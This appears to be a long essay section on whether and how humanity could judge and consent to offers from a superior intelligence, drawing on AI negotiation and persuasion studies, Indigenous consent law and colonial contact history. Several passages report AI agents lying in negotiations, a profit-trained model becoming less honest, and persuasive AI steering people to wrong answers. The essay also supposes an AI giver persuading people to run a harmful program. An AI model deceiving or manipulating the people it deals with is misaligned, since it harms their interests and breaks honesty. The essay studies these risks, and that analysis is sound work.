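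Rice's result doesn't rule out a proof about one particular program. The giver could supply a proof in Lean that its program never uses more than a fixed amount of memory, for example, or never sends data to another machine. Like the mathematicians, people could check the proof even though they couldn't read it. But they would have to specify which kinds of behaviour they wanted to exclude, so the proof would cover only dangers they had thought of. It would also have to describe the computers accurately, because a program may affect the world in ways that a mathematical model omits.

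Some ordinary services, which economists call credence goods, are also hard for customers to check, even after they have received them. A driver whose mechanic has replaced a part may never learn whether the old one was faulty. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026), which simulates such markets with AI systems as both experts and customers, notes that fraud by experts is often impossible to prove, which makes it hard to hold them legally liable. The driver can at least ask another mechanic, but humanity might have nobody else to ask who understood the program.

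### Bargaining with a more capable AI

Nobody has yet bargained with a superintelligence, but researchers have had stronger AI systems bargain with weaker ones and with people. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 of the company's employees traded their own belongings through AI agents in December 2025. The employees told Claude what they wanted to buy and sell, and the agents then bargained for a week without consulting them. The company ran four versions of the market at once. In two, every agent was Claude Opus 4.5, its most advanced model at the time. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting the smaller Haiku 4.5 instead, and nobody told them about the difference until the end.

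For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku when selling and paid $2.45 less when buying, compared with an average price of about $20. Opus sold a broken folding bicycle for $65, while Haiku sold the same bicycle to the same buyer for $38. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no significant difference.

The people with the weaker agent didn't notice their disadvantage, even though the survey showed them their results from all four markets. Participants rated the fairness of individual deals on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides. The average was 4.05 for deals made by Opus and 4.06 for those made by Haiku. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one of the two mixed markets and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred Opus's results and 11 preferred Haiku's, a split that could easily be due to chance. The participants were volunteers from the company that makes the models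 and had little money at stake, so people might pay closer attention to a larger deal.

In *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026), business students who had just taken a negotiation course bargained against OpenAI's GPT-5, which newer models have since overtaken. In 68 sessions about the price of a property, GPT-5 took an average of 60.3% of the gain from the deal. In 40 sessions about a job offer with several terms to settle, the students took 53.8%, a lead too small to be statistically significant. They had been coached for this kind of negotiation immediately beforehand, so it is unclear whether the coaching or the larger number of terms explains their better result.

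Earlier models showed similar gaps. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, compared deals between two copies of a strong model with deals in which one side used a weaker model. Weaker sellers earned 7% to 14% less, and weaker buyers paid 1% to 2% more. Some buying agents revealed their budget when the seller asked, and then paid more than the listed retail price.

A more capable negotiator can also increase the total gain by finding terms that suit both sides. In the simulated supply-chain deals of *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), the most capable group of models achieved 98.9% of the possible joint gain, compared with 91.0% for the least capable. The weaker side benefits only if it keeps enough of the increase. An equal split of the smaller total would give it 45.5% of the possible gain, so it would need about 46% of the larger total to do as well. The students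 who bargained over the property got less than 40%.

Knowing more doesn't always bring a better deal. In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) had five AI models bargain against copies of themselves over cheap goods such as rice and soap. In some rounds, only one side knew the other's limit (the most the buyer would pay or the least the seller would accept). The uninformed side took most of the gain in these rounds, although economic theory predicts that the informed side will. When both sides used Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, uninformed buyers got about 70% of the gain. The informed agents often made misleading claims but gained nothing by it.

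This changed when the researchers trained a small model to maximise its profit. It got better deals and became less honest, although they had not rewarded dishonesty as such. In one version, the trained seller pushed the average price above what the goods were worth to the buyer, so the buyer lost money by trading. The experiment hid price limits, not the quality of the goods, so it doesn't test adverse selection directly. But it suggests that how a system was trained can matter as much as what it knows.

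AI systems also seem to lie more when the other side can't check their claims. In the PieArena negotiations between AI models, Zhu and colleagues used another AI to identify lies. One OpenAI model, o4-mini-high, had a lie rate of 6.4% when there were several terms to settle and 46.8% when there was only a price. Zhu and colleagues suggest that bargaining over price alone depends more on claims about costs, urgency or rival offers, which are hard to verify. Models that lied more than their opponents tended to take a slightly larger share.

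People might send an AI to negotiate for them, but an AI that accepts most offers is a poor defence against adverse selection. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) put humans and AI models in the same trading game and found that the models accepted most offers, while humans made concessions partly out of fairness.

The losses in these experiments were modest, partly because the gaps in ability were small and the goods were familiar. Someone buying a used bicycle knows roughly what bicycles cost, which limits how much a skilled seller can charge. Someone offered an unreadable program to run for a century would have no similar knowledge to limit their losses.

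### Persuasion

A more capable party could also change people's minds about an offer before they decide. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) describes research in which nearly 77,000 people discussed political issues with AI models. Training the models to persuade made them up to 51% more persuasive, and changing their instructions made them up to 27% more persuasive. The methods that made the models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

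Schoenegger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders*, paid people for correct answers in a quiz while a human or an AI tried to talk them into a particular answer. The human persuaders could earn a bonus for succeeding, but the AI was more persuasive, whether it argued for right or wrong answers. People it steered towards wrong answers earned less.

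If an adviser can argue as convincingly for a falsehood as for the truth, people learn little from being convinced. The giver in the reactor offer could probably explain a harmful program as persuasively as a harmless one, but it could not make a faulty reactor pass an honest test of its output.

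## Who may accept for humanity, and what may be given up

Even an offer that passed every test would need someone to accept it. A person's consent can make it permissible to do something that would otherwise wrong her, such as operating on her. It does this only if she can understand and weigh the decision, has enough information, and is free from improper pressure. She must also have the authority to decide the matter and a real chance to refuse.

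### Could humanity meet these conditions?

People can be capable of consenting even when the other party is more intelligent. A patient can consent to an operation without knowing as much medicine as the surgeon, as long as she understands what it is for and what may go wrong. But capacity varies with the decision, which is why a ten-year-old can choose a library book but can't take out a mortgage. Some offers may have consequences that no human could grasp, however well they were explained. People would then be in the child's position, with no parent to decide for them. Humanity also has no single mind, so its capacity depends on institutions that can collect evidence, hear objections and reach a conclusion.

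The reactor offer provides too little information, because nobody on Earth knows what the program does. Consent could still be valid. Volunteers in the first trial of a new drug also agree to unknown effects, and their consent is valid if the researchers tell them honestly what is unknown. But such a trial starts with a few people who can leave at any time, whereas the reactor offer would enrol everyone at once for a hundred years.

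Acceptance is free only if it is given without the kind of duress or undue influence that would let a court cancel a contract. Need alone doesn't make it unfree, since a dying patient can validly agree to surgery.

The chance to refuse an offer usually depends on the other side's restraint, but for humanity it would also depend on other humans. If the giver broadcast the designs and the program to the whole planet, a government could refuse them only for itself, and anyone else with a large enough computer could still accept them.

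### Free, prior and informed consent

The most developed standard for consent by a whole people comes from Indigenous rights. The United Nations (2007) included it in the Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, and the UN Expert Mechanism on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples' *Free, prior and informed consent* (2018) explains what each word requires.

"Free" rules out intimidation, coercion and manipulation. It also means that a people chooses its own representatives and helps decide how the talks run. "Prior" means that talks begin while the project is still being designed, and that the people have time to study it and decide in their own way. "Informed" means that the people are told the project's purpose, size and possible harms, and whether it can be reversed, in a language they understand. Their institutions should also have the resources to deal with technical questions. "Consent"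 means an explicit agreement, normally in writing, to each phase of the project. It has to be ongoing, so the parties must set times to review and renew it.

An offer from 1,000 light years away would fail the "prior" requirement of free, prior and informed consent, because the sender would have fixed the terms before anyone on Earth heard of them. An AI, by contrast, could draft its terms with people. The rule about representatives is especially useful because, without it, a stronger party could seek out the group most willing to agree and treat it as speaking for humanity. The UN Expert Mechanism on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples adds that an isolated people can express refusal by avoiding contact. By the same reasoning, a giver could not treat silence from Earth as acceptance.

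Lawyers disagree about whether the standard amounts to a veto, partly because the declaration's wording varies. Under Articles 10 and 29, nobody may relocate Indigenous peoples or store hazardous materials on their land without their consent. Articles 19 and 32 require states only to consult them "in order to obtain" consent before passing laws or approving projects that affect them. In 2009 James Anaya, then the UN's special rapporteur on Indigenous rights, wrote that the standard gives no general veto and makes consent the objective of consultation. Some Indigenous organisations answer that a project should go ahead only if the people concerned agree.

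The UN Expert Mechanism on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples thinks that arguing about a "veto" undermines the consent standard. It says the need for consent grows with a project's likely impact. A state that proceeds after a refusal must prove that doing so is necessary and proportionate to protect the human rights of society as a whole, and profit doesn't count as a justification. Colombia's Constitutional Court requires consent if a project would displace a people, store toxic waste on its land or threaten its existence. This comes close to recognising a veto, if the word means that refusal normally settles the matter when a people's survival is at stake. Hardly anyone defends an absolute power to block every project for any reason.

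Recent Canadian rulings show how much the standard depends on domestic law. The Kebaowek First Nation challenged the approval of a site for low-level radioactive waste at Chalk River, Ontario. In 2025 the Federal Court agreed that the nuclear regulator should have taken the standard into account, but said the standard was not a veto. The Federal Court of Appeal overturned this ruling on 16 October 2026. According to McMillan LLP's *Federal Court Of Appeal Rules Federal UNDRIP Law Does Not Incorporate UNDRIP* (2026), the appeal judges held that Canada's law on the declaration only creates a framework for putting it into effect later. JFK Law LLP's *UNDRIP’s Promise Deferred* (2026) describes a gap between what Canada has promised and what Indigenous peoples can enforce.

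The question remains open. In a separate case about mining claims, British Columbia's appeal court ruled two to one that judges may test the province's laws against the declaration (Mondaq, *B.C. Court Of Appeal Finds Mineral Tenure Regime Inconsistent With UNDRIP*). The law firm Torys expects the Supreme Court of Canada to hear that case in 2027 (*Kebaowek*, 2026). Indigenous peoples in Canada can at least argue their case before judges whom the government obeys, which humans probably couldn't do against a stronger civilisation.

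### Who could say yes?

No existing body has the authority to accept an offer for the whole species. Shakouri Hassanabadi's *Legal implications of an encounter with extraterrestrial intelligence* finds nothing in international or space law that directly addresses who could negotiate and sign for humanity. The 1967 Outer Space Treaty calls astronauts "envoys of mankind" but gives them no power to make agreements.

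A state can sign a treaty for itself, but under the law of treaties it can't impose duties on another state that hasn't agreed. Many governments have a weak claim to speak even for their own citizens.

The UN General Assembly includes nearly every state, but each has one vote whatever its population. A two-thirds majority could therefore represent less than a tenth of the world's people. Its resolutions on such matters, including the declaration on Indigenous rights, also aren't binding. Mondaq's *The UNDRIP Trajectory In Canada* recounts that Canada voted against the declaration in 2007 and put on record that it had no legal effect there. States that lost a vote on an extraterrestrial offer could likewise say that the result had no legal effect in their countries. The Security Council can bind states, but only to keep the peace, and any of its five permanent members can block a decision.

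A referendum would have a better claim to speak for people themselves. Bohlander's *Joining the “Galactic Club”* (2021) suggests a species-wide vote with a high threshold. But no worldwide electoral roll exists, and some governments would not hold an honest vote. Even if 80% of an electorate of five billion voted in favour, a billion people would not have agreed. A majority can reasonably decide how to use what everyone shares, but it can't waive the rights of someone who voted no.

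A private discoverer, such as an astronomer who picks up a message or a company whose own AI makes the offer, has the weakest claim to accept for humanity but might be the first to act. Receiving an offer addressed to humanity doesn't give the recipient authority to accept it on everyone's behalf. The astronomers' declaration asks astronomers not to reply before international consultations, but it doesn't cover AI companies. A company would also own computers that could run the program, which would entitle it to take risks with its own machines but not with other people's.

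The most defensible way to accept for humanity would probably be a treaty that took effect only after nearly all states had ratified it, each after a referendum. This would take years, and the treaty would still bind some people against their will.

### When one group accepts for everyone

Suppose a country with 4% of the world's population could accept the reactor offer alone. It would gain 10 from the designs, while the program would cause an expected loss of 100, spread evenly over everyone on Earth. The country would bear only 4 of that loss, so it would have a net gain of 6, while the world would have a net loss of 90.

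Even unselfish governments could produce the same result by mistake. If 200 governments could each accept a harmful offer, and each independently had a 1% chance of misjudging it, the chance that at least one would accept is

1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 87%.

If any government could accept an offer for humanity on its own, one government's mistake could bind everyone, a problem philosophers call the unilateralist's curse. If every government had a veto instead, and each independently had a 1% chance of wrongly rejecting a good offer, 87% of good offers would be blocked. Requiring a large majority is better than either rule.

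Not every offer needs a world vote. The sliding scale for Indigenous consent is a sensible guide because it gives people more say when a decision affects them more. Those affected also help to assess the effects, since they may notice harms that others miss. One country could accept a collection of alien poetry by itself, but it should not run a program nobody can read on computers connected to everyone else's.

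People who never agreed would keep their right to complain. In 1941 an international tribunal held Canada responsible for fumes from a smelter that had damaged land in the United States. A country whose power grid failed because its neighbour had accepted the reactor offer could make a similar claim. But compensation would come only after the damage, and no neighbour could afford to pay for a worldwide disaster.

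### People not yet born

Most of the people who would live under the reactor agreement don't exist yet, so they can't consent to it. Their lack of consent can't be a decisive objection, because governments constantly make choices that affect future people, such as building dams and burying nuclear waste. Refusing the agreement would affect them too, by leaving them without cheap, clean power.

People alive now would have to act more like trustees for future people. Canadian law contains a version of this idea. In 2014 the country's Supreme Court ruled that a government may override an Indigenous group's refusal of a project only under strict conditions. According to the UN Expert Mechanism on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, one condition is that the project must not substantially deprive the group's future generations of the benefit of their land.

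A bargain this large would change who meets whom, and therefore which children are born. Someone born eighty years later might owe her existence to the bargain, which makes it hard to say that it left her worse off. The philosopher Derek Parfit called this the non-identity problem. The problem doesn't excuse every bargain, because a child born into slavery under her great-grandparents' treaty is wronged even if she would not otherwise have existed.

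Irreversible terms need much stronger justification than terms that later generations can change, because everyone afterwards has to live with one generation's mistake. A reactor agreement that needed renewal every ten years would give people nine chances to stop during the century, provided they could still manage without the reactors.

### Bohlander's Galactic Club

Some terms might be unacceptable even if everyone had a vote, and Bohlander examines which ones in a case study. In his scenario, an interstellar network of civilisations invites humanity to join on condition that humans adapt their law. He also considers a milder version, in which adopting the network's rules is optional but only members that adopt them all receive the full benefits.

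The network might regulate almost everything, or it might do as some colonial powers did and impose criminal and tax law but leave marriage and inheritance to local custom. Bohlander presumes that a voluntary network of very different species would interfere as little as possible.

He tests the invitation against the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a binding treaty from 1966 that had 173 parties in 2019, though not China. He considers the treaty close to a statement of humanity's shared legal views. He regards the principles in its preamble, that all people have inherent dignity and equal rights, as non-negotiable. He then sorts the rights in Articles 1 to 27.

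| Right | Articles | Bohlander's assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition as a person before the law | 16 | Non-negotiable |
| Self-determination | 1 | Core probably non-negotiable; members should be free to leave |
| Equality | 2, 3, 26 | Essence non-negotiable |
| Freedom from torture and slavery | 7, 8 | Presumption against any negotiation |
| Life | 6 | Joining a network that uses the death penalty is conceivable |
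| Voting and public office | 25 | Wide room for variation, but citizens need some part in government |
| Liberty, fair trial, no retroactive punishment | 9–11, 14, 15 | Some room to adapt |
| Freedom of movement | 12, 13 | Little conflict likely |
| Expression, assembly, association | 19, 21, 22 | Negotiable |
| Family and children | 23, 24 | Probably left to each species |
| Privacy | 17 | Collective-minded species may see no use for it |
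| Minority cultures | 27 | Compromises that would seem intolerable among humans alone |
| Religion | 18 | Among the hardest negotiations |

The network might, for example, have suppressed religion after its own religious wars and now require new members to give up public worship. Bohlander also expects some people would turn violent if contact threatened the beliefs that define them.

The covenant lists rights that states may not suspend even in an emergency, but Bohlander finds that this list doesn't match his own. The covenant's list includes the bans on retroactive punishment and on jailing people merely because they can't fulfil a contract, both of which he thinks humans might negotiate. It omits self-determination. It also includes religious freedom, which is a reason to put that right closer to the non-negotiable group than he does.

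He sees room to bargain over fair trials because countries already conduct them in many ways. That variation shows there are different ways to meet the standard, but it doesn't justify falling below it. Free expression also deserves more protection than he gives it. If nobody could criticise the network, people would struggle to learn that membership was harming them, so their freedom to leave would be of little use.

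Bohlander concludes that humans could realistically be left with very few core rules that they all accept. His list depends on whether the other side recognises rights. A hive mind might think that its members have none but that one hive has rights against another. The list is also incomplete. One of his reviewers asked what humans would do if the network demanded hybrids of human and alien DNA, or forbade killing animals for food. Bohlander can't say what such a network would want, but he argues that people can work out now what they would refuse to give up, though even agreement among humans would take a long time.

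### Accepting on conditions

Humanity might be able to join a network without accepting all of its law. Bohlander briefly mentions the German *Solange* ("as long as") cases as an example of how overlapping legal systems can work. The judgments contain a good model for joining the network, though he doesn't develop it.

The first case concerned a German company with a licence to export 20,000 tons of ground maize. European rules required a deposit, which the company lost after using only part of the licence. It sued, and the European Court of Justice upheld the rules and held that national law could not override them. In its *Solange I-Beschluß* (1974), the German Federal Constitutional Court disagreed with the European court about who had final authority. As long as the European Community had no adequate catalogue of fundamental rights adopted by a parliament, the German judges would check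 its rules against the rights in Germany's constitution. They could not declare a European rule invalid, but they could stop German authorities from applying it. The company still lost, because the judges found that the deposit violated none of those rights.

In its *Solange II* decision (1986), the German Federal Constitutional Court reversed the presumption. It found that European protection of fundamental rights was now substantially similar to Germany's, and said it would no longer review European rules against the German constitution as long as that remained true.

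Humanity could join a network on similar terms. At first, a human court would review each network rule and block any that violated core rights on Earth. If, over time, the network itself proved to protect those rights well enough, the court could stop its reviews but keep the power to resume them. Humanity could then base its trust on evidence, without giving up its last safeguard when it joined.

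The comparison has limits. West Germany was one of the Community's largest members, so the Community had strong reasons to accommodate its judges. A galactic network might expel humanity, or enforce its rules anyway. The German judges could also read the rules they were reviewing, whereas nobody could read the program in the reactor offer.

### Should some rights be beyond any price?

A fixed list of non-negotiable rights could lead to millions of preventable deaths. Nearly five million children under five die every year. Suppose the network could prevent almost all of those deaths, but would do so only if humans gave up their standing as persons before the law. If humanity refused for ten years to protect that right, nearly fifty million children would die, and they have rights too, including the right to life.

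One reply is that a list of rights gives little protection if people will trade those rights away for a large enough offer. A giver that can copy its knowledge with almost no effort can keep adding to its offer until people agree. If it knows that they will never trade away certain rights, it has less reason to ask for them. But like any refusal of unfair terms, this fails if the giver leaves, and the children still die.

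A better reply is that the people who accept would be giving away something that isn't theirs. Individuals may give up a great deal on their own behalf, as monks do when they take vows of poverty and obedience. But under the network's terms, people who had voted no and people not yet born would also lose their legal standing. The exchange would also make its own benefit insecure, because humans without legal standing could not complain if the network later withheld the medicine.

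These replies justify a short list of rights that may not be given up. It should include freedom from slavery and torture, legal personhood, basic equality and the freedom to leave. It should also include freedom to criticise the agreement, because the other rights are hard to defend without it. Letting millions die to preserve a particular rule about retroactive punishment would be much harder to justify.

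Even a short list might have to give way if refusal meant extinction. People could then accept under protest, without being fully bound afterwards.

The reactor offer conflicts with the short list most clearly because people could not leave for a hundred years. It doesn't require slavery or deny anyone legal personhood. People could propose the same exchange with a right to stop the program at any time. If the giver wanted only harmless computation, it could accept that change and risk only the unfinished work.

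## What happened when unequal human societies met

Many human communities have answered offers from far more powerful humans, some by accepting gifts and others by signing treaties. Their history shows what happened after they agreed, which nobody can work out from principles of fairness and consent alone. No human community has ever answered an offer from a superior non-human intelligence, and this history is an imperfect guide to doing so because both sides were human and the stronger one usually wanted land.

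### Gifts to isolated peoples in Brazil

In 1909 a Brazilian military engineer ordered his assistant, Severiano Godofredo d'Albuquerque, to pacify the Nambikwara, an isolated people who lived in the path of a new telegraph line. Albuquerque built a small post on their land, planted a garden and let them raid it. As the raids became more frequent, he began leaving out metal tools. In August 1910 a chief came to the garden in daylight, and Albuquerque embraced him and dressed him in European clothes. According to Rainforest Journalism Fund's *How to Court an Isolated Tribe* (2015), missionaries developed this method, known as the "attraction front", and Brazilian officials later adopted it.

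At first the Nambikwara traded woven ornaments and manioc flour for tools. Nearly sixty years later an elderly man, Vitorino Nambikwara, recalled that the men at the post had soon demanded labour and cut off anyone who refused. His people could have turned down the first machete and been no worse off, but by the time of these demands they depended on steel axes and machetes, so the outsiders could threaten them simply by withholding what they had once given away.

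Contact also killed many people. Brazil has no systematic records of these deaths, but *Better alone than in bad company* (Rodrigues, Albertoni and Mendonça, 2020) collects 14 cases in which peoples lost between 17.5% and 92.7% of their population.

| People | Period | Population before | Population after | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaingang of São Paulo | 1912–1956 | 1,200 | 87 | 92.7% |
| Nambikwara | 1948–1956 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 90.0% |
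| Panará | 1967–1975 | 450 | 79 | 82.4% |
| Awá-Guajá of Alto Turiaçu | 1976–1981 | 91 | 25 | 72.5% |
| Urubu Kaapor | 1950–1951 | 750 | 590 | 21.3% |
| Upper Xingu groups | 1954–1955 | 650 | 536 | 17.5% |

The starting figures are rough. The Rainforest Journalism Fund puts the Nambikwara at about 5,000 at the start of the twentieth century and 550 in 1969. Its starting figure is about half the one in the table, but the rate of loss is almost the same.

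Disease caused most of the harm. *Mortality from contact-related epidemics among indigenous populations in Greater Amazonia* (Walker, Sattenspiel and Hill, 2015) covers 117 epidemics that struck 59 societies between 1875 and 2008. The median epidemic hit a population of 180 and killed 18% of it within a year. Nobody in an isolated village had been exposed to these viruses before, so everyone fell ill at once and hardly anyone could fetch food or water. During a flu epidemic in 1981, a government worker reached an Arara village where one woman and a boy of about seven were feeding everybody else.

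Rodrigues and colleagues think the gifts that the government's contact team left for the Panará may have carried flu. Many Panará began to cough and die while they were still running away from the team. Researchers later tested the blood of adult survivors and found no antibodies against the flu strains that had circulated before 1967, when the team started work. Flu viruses survive only a day or two on hard surfaces, so infection through the gifts is possible but hard to prove.

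Some of the men who led the contact teams eventually concluded that good intentions made little difference. One of them, Sydney Possuelo, took part in contacts with seven peoples and each time saw them lose their language, land and autonomy, and saw many of them die, according to Superinteressante's *Por que o Brasil não faz contato com povos indígenas isolados?* In June 1987 he organised a meeting of these frontiersmen, who agreed that the government should make contact only when a group was in danger. Until then, the government had often made contact to clear the way for roads and dams, according to Indigenous Peoples in Brazil's *Isolated groups*.

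Under the new policy, government teams monitor isolated peoples from a distance and try to keep loggers and miners off their land. They still leave out machetes and axes in some places, but now so that people who need tools won't have to approach a village. The Massaco, who receive these tools, have more than doubled in number since the early 1990s, according to PetaPixel's *Photos Taken on Remote Cameras Reveal Uncontacted Tribe in Amazon Rainforest* (2024). The same gift can draw people into dependence or help them stay away, depending on what the giver wants.

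### The dispute over controlled contact

In June 2015 the anthropologists Robert Walker and Kim Hill argued in an editorial in *Science* that governments should abandon the no-contact policy toward isolated tribes. According to ASU News' *Controlled contact key to protecting isolated tribes*, they thought outsiders would reach every isolated group sooner or later, so a planned contact with doctors and interpreters who stayed for at least a year would be safer than an accidental one with loggers or drug smugglers.

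Their best evidence came from Hill's fieldwork. In 1978 missionaries and anthropologists gave antibiotics and food to a newly contacted band of 25 Aché in Paraguay, and only one person died from the contact. Nobody died in another Aché group of 35. Walker and colleagues found that epidemics had become less deadly over time, and that those since 2000 had each killed fewer than 5% of the population. But their data included only four epidemics since 2000, and two were hepatitis, which is rarely fatal. Care also had to continue for years. Missionaries looked after the Yora people of Peru for up to six months, but dozens died within weeks after the missionaries went on leave.

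Indigenous organisations across South America rejected the proposal as "dangerous and illegal" in Survival International's *Open letter to U.S. anthropologists Kim Hill and Robert S. Walker*. In *Scientists Must Let World’s Most Isolated Tribes Make Own Decisions*, the journalist David Hill (2015) pointed out that the editorial used the Yora as an example of peaceful contact, although almost half of them died within six months. He also disputed that accidents were the main danger, since only one of the five most recent lasting contacts with new groups in Peru might, by his count, have begun by accident. Missionaries, loggers or energy companies had sought the other four, and a government can stop many such attempts by refusing permits.

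Feather (2015) warned in *Isolated tribes* that oil companies and loggers would use any official contact programme to reach the tribes' land. Time quotes a 2016 open letter from Funai, Brazil's Indigenous affairs agency, signed by 18 experts: "There is never absolute control in contact situations."

Walker and Hill returned to the question with Kesler in *Are Isolated Indigenous Populations Headed toward Extinction?* (2016), using satellite images to measure the clearings of eight isolated groups over 10 to 14 years. One group, of about 400 people, was growing, while the other seven were small and showed no sizeable growth. They recommended well-organised contact with groups that aren't growing. But they acknowledge that a group may clear less land because it is hiding or has taken up hunting. A small population that isn't growing also isn't necessarily dying out.

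Later contacts support both sides. In June 2014 seven young men from the isolated Xinane people came to a village near the Peruvian border after an attack by outsiders. Some were coughing within a day, and the first doctor arrived about a week after that. All seven recovered, and relatives later came for vaccinations, according to Rainforest Journalism Fund's *Is Brazil Prepared for a 'Decade of Contacts' with Emerging Tribes?* (2015). The doctor, the same Rodrigues who later wrote about the death tolls, noted that the virus happened to be mild and that influenza might have killed many of them. Rodrigues and colleagues report no deaths or epidemics in this contact or in two others in 2015 and 2019.

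A good outcome depends on more than survival. Late in 2014, loggers cornered two isolated Awá women and a teenage boy, who took refuge in a village. Doctors treated the women for tuberculosis, but a year later both fled back to the forest. One soon died. The other eventually returned and told relatives that she had become terrified of medicine and was tired of outsiders handling her.

On 16 November 2026 about twenty isolated Awá began to approach a Guajajara village in north-eastern Brazil and asked for food. *Brasil monta sala de crise após contacto de indígenas isolados* (dnoticias.pt, 2026) reports that Brazil's minister for Indigenous peoples suggested they might be calling for help, and that a Guajajara leader said the two peoples' languages were too different for easy conversation. Health workers went to the area, but the government kept to its policy of not seeking contact. *Gli Awá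 chiedono cibo, il Brasile attiva la protezione sanitaria* (Metrotoday, 2026) reports that some of the Awá were still visiting the Guajajara on 20 November and that nobody has established why they came.

The evidence is strong that doctors should be ready before contact, but much weaker on whether outsiders should start it. Walker and Hill argued that isolated people would probably choose contact if they knew nobody would massacre or enslave them. That may be true of some, but a superior intelligence could make the same argument about humans who turned it down. If one side could override any refusal by citing the other's ignorance, the less informed side could never refuse.

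### The Treaty of Waitangi

Unlike isolated peoples in Brazil, Māori had written terms to rely on, in an English and a Māori version. On 6 February 1840, William Hobson, representing the British Crown, and more than forty Māori chiefs signed a treaty at Waitangi in northern New Zealand. By the end of the year over 500 chiefs had signed, all but 39 of them on the Māori text, which the missionary Henry Williams and his son had translated from English overnight.

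| Article | English text | Māori text, in translation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The chiefs give up all the rights and powers of sovereignty | The chiefs give the Queen *kāwanatanga*, or governorship |
| 2 | Māori keep possession of their lands, forests, fisheries and other property | Māori keep *tino rangatiratanga*, or full chieftainship, over their lands, villages and everything they treasure |
| 3 | Māori receive royal protection and the rights of British subjects | Much the same |

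The British believed they had acquired supreme authority over the country. Many chiefs believed they had accepted a governor who would control the unruly British settlers, while they went on ruling their own people. The northern chief Nōpera Panakareao said in 1840 that only the shadow of the land was going to the Queen and the substance would remain with Māori. About a year later he thought it was the other way round.

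*Kāwanatanga* was a new word, formed from the English "governor", which Māori knew mainly from the Bible and from dealings with New South Wales. When Williams translated a declaration of Māori independence in 1835, he had used a stronger word, *mana*, meaning authority and prestige, in the phrase for sovereign power. Historians disagree about whether he avoided it in 1840 because he knew that no chief would sign away his *mana*, or because he thought "governorship" described the arrangement better.

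The difference in meaning mattered little at first, because the British could not have enforced their version. About 80,000 Māori and 2,000 Europeans lived in New Zealand in 1840. By the end of the 1850s, settlers outnumbered Māori. In the 1860s the government fought Māori who resisted its authority, and it confiscated more than a million hectares of Māori land. In 1877 the country's chief justice dismissed the treaty as "a simple nullity".

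New Zealand's Parliament began to address the problem in 1975, when it created the Waitangi Tribunal to hear Māori claims. The tribunal had authority to settle differences between the two texts, and from 1985 it could examine events going back to 1840. In 1987 the Court of Appeal held that the treaty required both sides to act reasonably and in good faith, much like business partners. Governments have since apologised to many tribes and paid compensation worth a small fraction of what the tribes had lost, including NZ$170 million each to Waikato-Tainui and Ngāi Tahu in the 1990s.

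In 2014 the tribunal concluded that the northern chiefs who signed in February 1840 had not given up sovereignty. The government replied that the Crown was still sovereign. Most of the tribunal's recommendations don't bind the government, and Parliament can change the law on the treaty by an ordinary vote. In April 2025 Parliament rejected a bill that would have redefined the treaty's principles, by 112 votes to 11. The stronger party was therefore listening to Māori by choice and could stop doing so.

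### Reading treaties as the weaker side understood them

US judges developed a rule for this kind of misunderstanding. American officials usually wrote the treaties with Native nations in English and had the advantage in bargaining. Justice John McLean therefore argued in 1832 that courts should interpret the treaties as the Native signatories had understood them. The Supreme Court applied the rule in 1899, holding that courts should read a treaty's words as the Native side would naturally understand them rather than by their technical legal meaning.

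The rule has had large practical effects. In treaties of 1854 and 1855, tribes in what is now Washington State gave up most of their land but kept the right to fish at their usual places "in common with" the settlers. The negotiators spoke Chinook Jargon, a trade language with only a few hundred words. State officials later read the phrase as giving tribal members only the same chance to fish as anyone else, and the tribes' share of the salmon fell to around 5%. In 1974 federal judge George Boldt ruled that the tribes were entitled to take up to half the harvestable fish that passed those places. The Supreme Court upheld most of his decision in 1979.

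A rule for interpreting treaties can't help when the signers don't represent their nation. In 1835 a small group of Cherokee without authority from their government signed a treaty that exchanged the nation's homeland for land in the west. Most Cherokee opposed it, but the US Senate ratified it by a single vote. In 1838 soldiers began forcing some 16,000 people to leave, and perhaps a quarter of them died.

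The stronger side may break a treaty even when everybody understands it. Under a treaty of 1867, nobody could take more land from the Kiowa and their neighbours unless three-quarters of the adult men agreed. Congress took land without the required consent, and in 1903 the Supreme Court ruled that Congress was entitled to override the treaty. In 1980 the court upheld an award of more than $100 million to the Sioux for the Black Hills, which Congress had taken in 1877. The Sioux have refused the money because they want the land back.

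Judges can also disagree about what the signatories understood. In 2023 the US Supreme Court decided by five votes to four that an 1868 treaty with the Navajo did not oblige the government to secure water for their reservation. The dissenting judges thought the Navajo would have expected more from a promise of a permanent home in a desert. The rule of reading treaties as the signatories understood them works best where the stronger side has agreed to independent courts and its legislature does not override their decisions.

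### How far the comparison holds

In *Stranger danger*, Hickman and Boatright (2017) accept that past encounters are the only evidence available but identify three limits to it. Nobody has observed a meeting between two unrelated species with human-level intelligence. All known cases involve animals from Earth, where competition may have made life unusually aggressive. The parties also met physically, whereas first contact with extraterrestrials would probably be by radio.

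The death rates in Amazonia can't be used to estimate the danger from an AI or a distant civilisation, because the germs that caused them spread between humans, whose bodies are similar. Desire for land explains much of what happened in New Zealand and the United States. A civilisation 1,000 light years away would have less reason to want people's land, though an AI might want their electricity and computers.

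The record could also be too hopeful a guide to contact. Possuelo and Boldt both belonged to the stronger society and could recognise that its victims suffered much as they themselves would. Humans would have no reason to expect such critics among beings with different minds.

Hickman and Boatright report that the anthropologist Kathryn Denning considers the conquest of the Americas a poor model for contact, and that she suggests colonial encounters may look less negative in the long run because they produced vibrant mixed societies. Hickman and Boatright object that no Tasmanians remain to dispute this. Thousands of people do descend from Tasmania's first inhabitants, and colonists often declared living peoples extinct. But the survival of descendants doesn't make up for the people who were killed.

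Each side in a conquest was also divided, which popular accounts leave out. Cortés defeated the Aztecs with the help of tens of thousands of Indigenous allies who had their own reasons to fight. Humans might likewise split over an offer from a superior intelligence, and some might help it against the rest.

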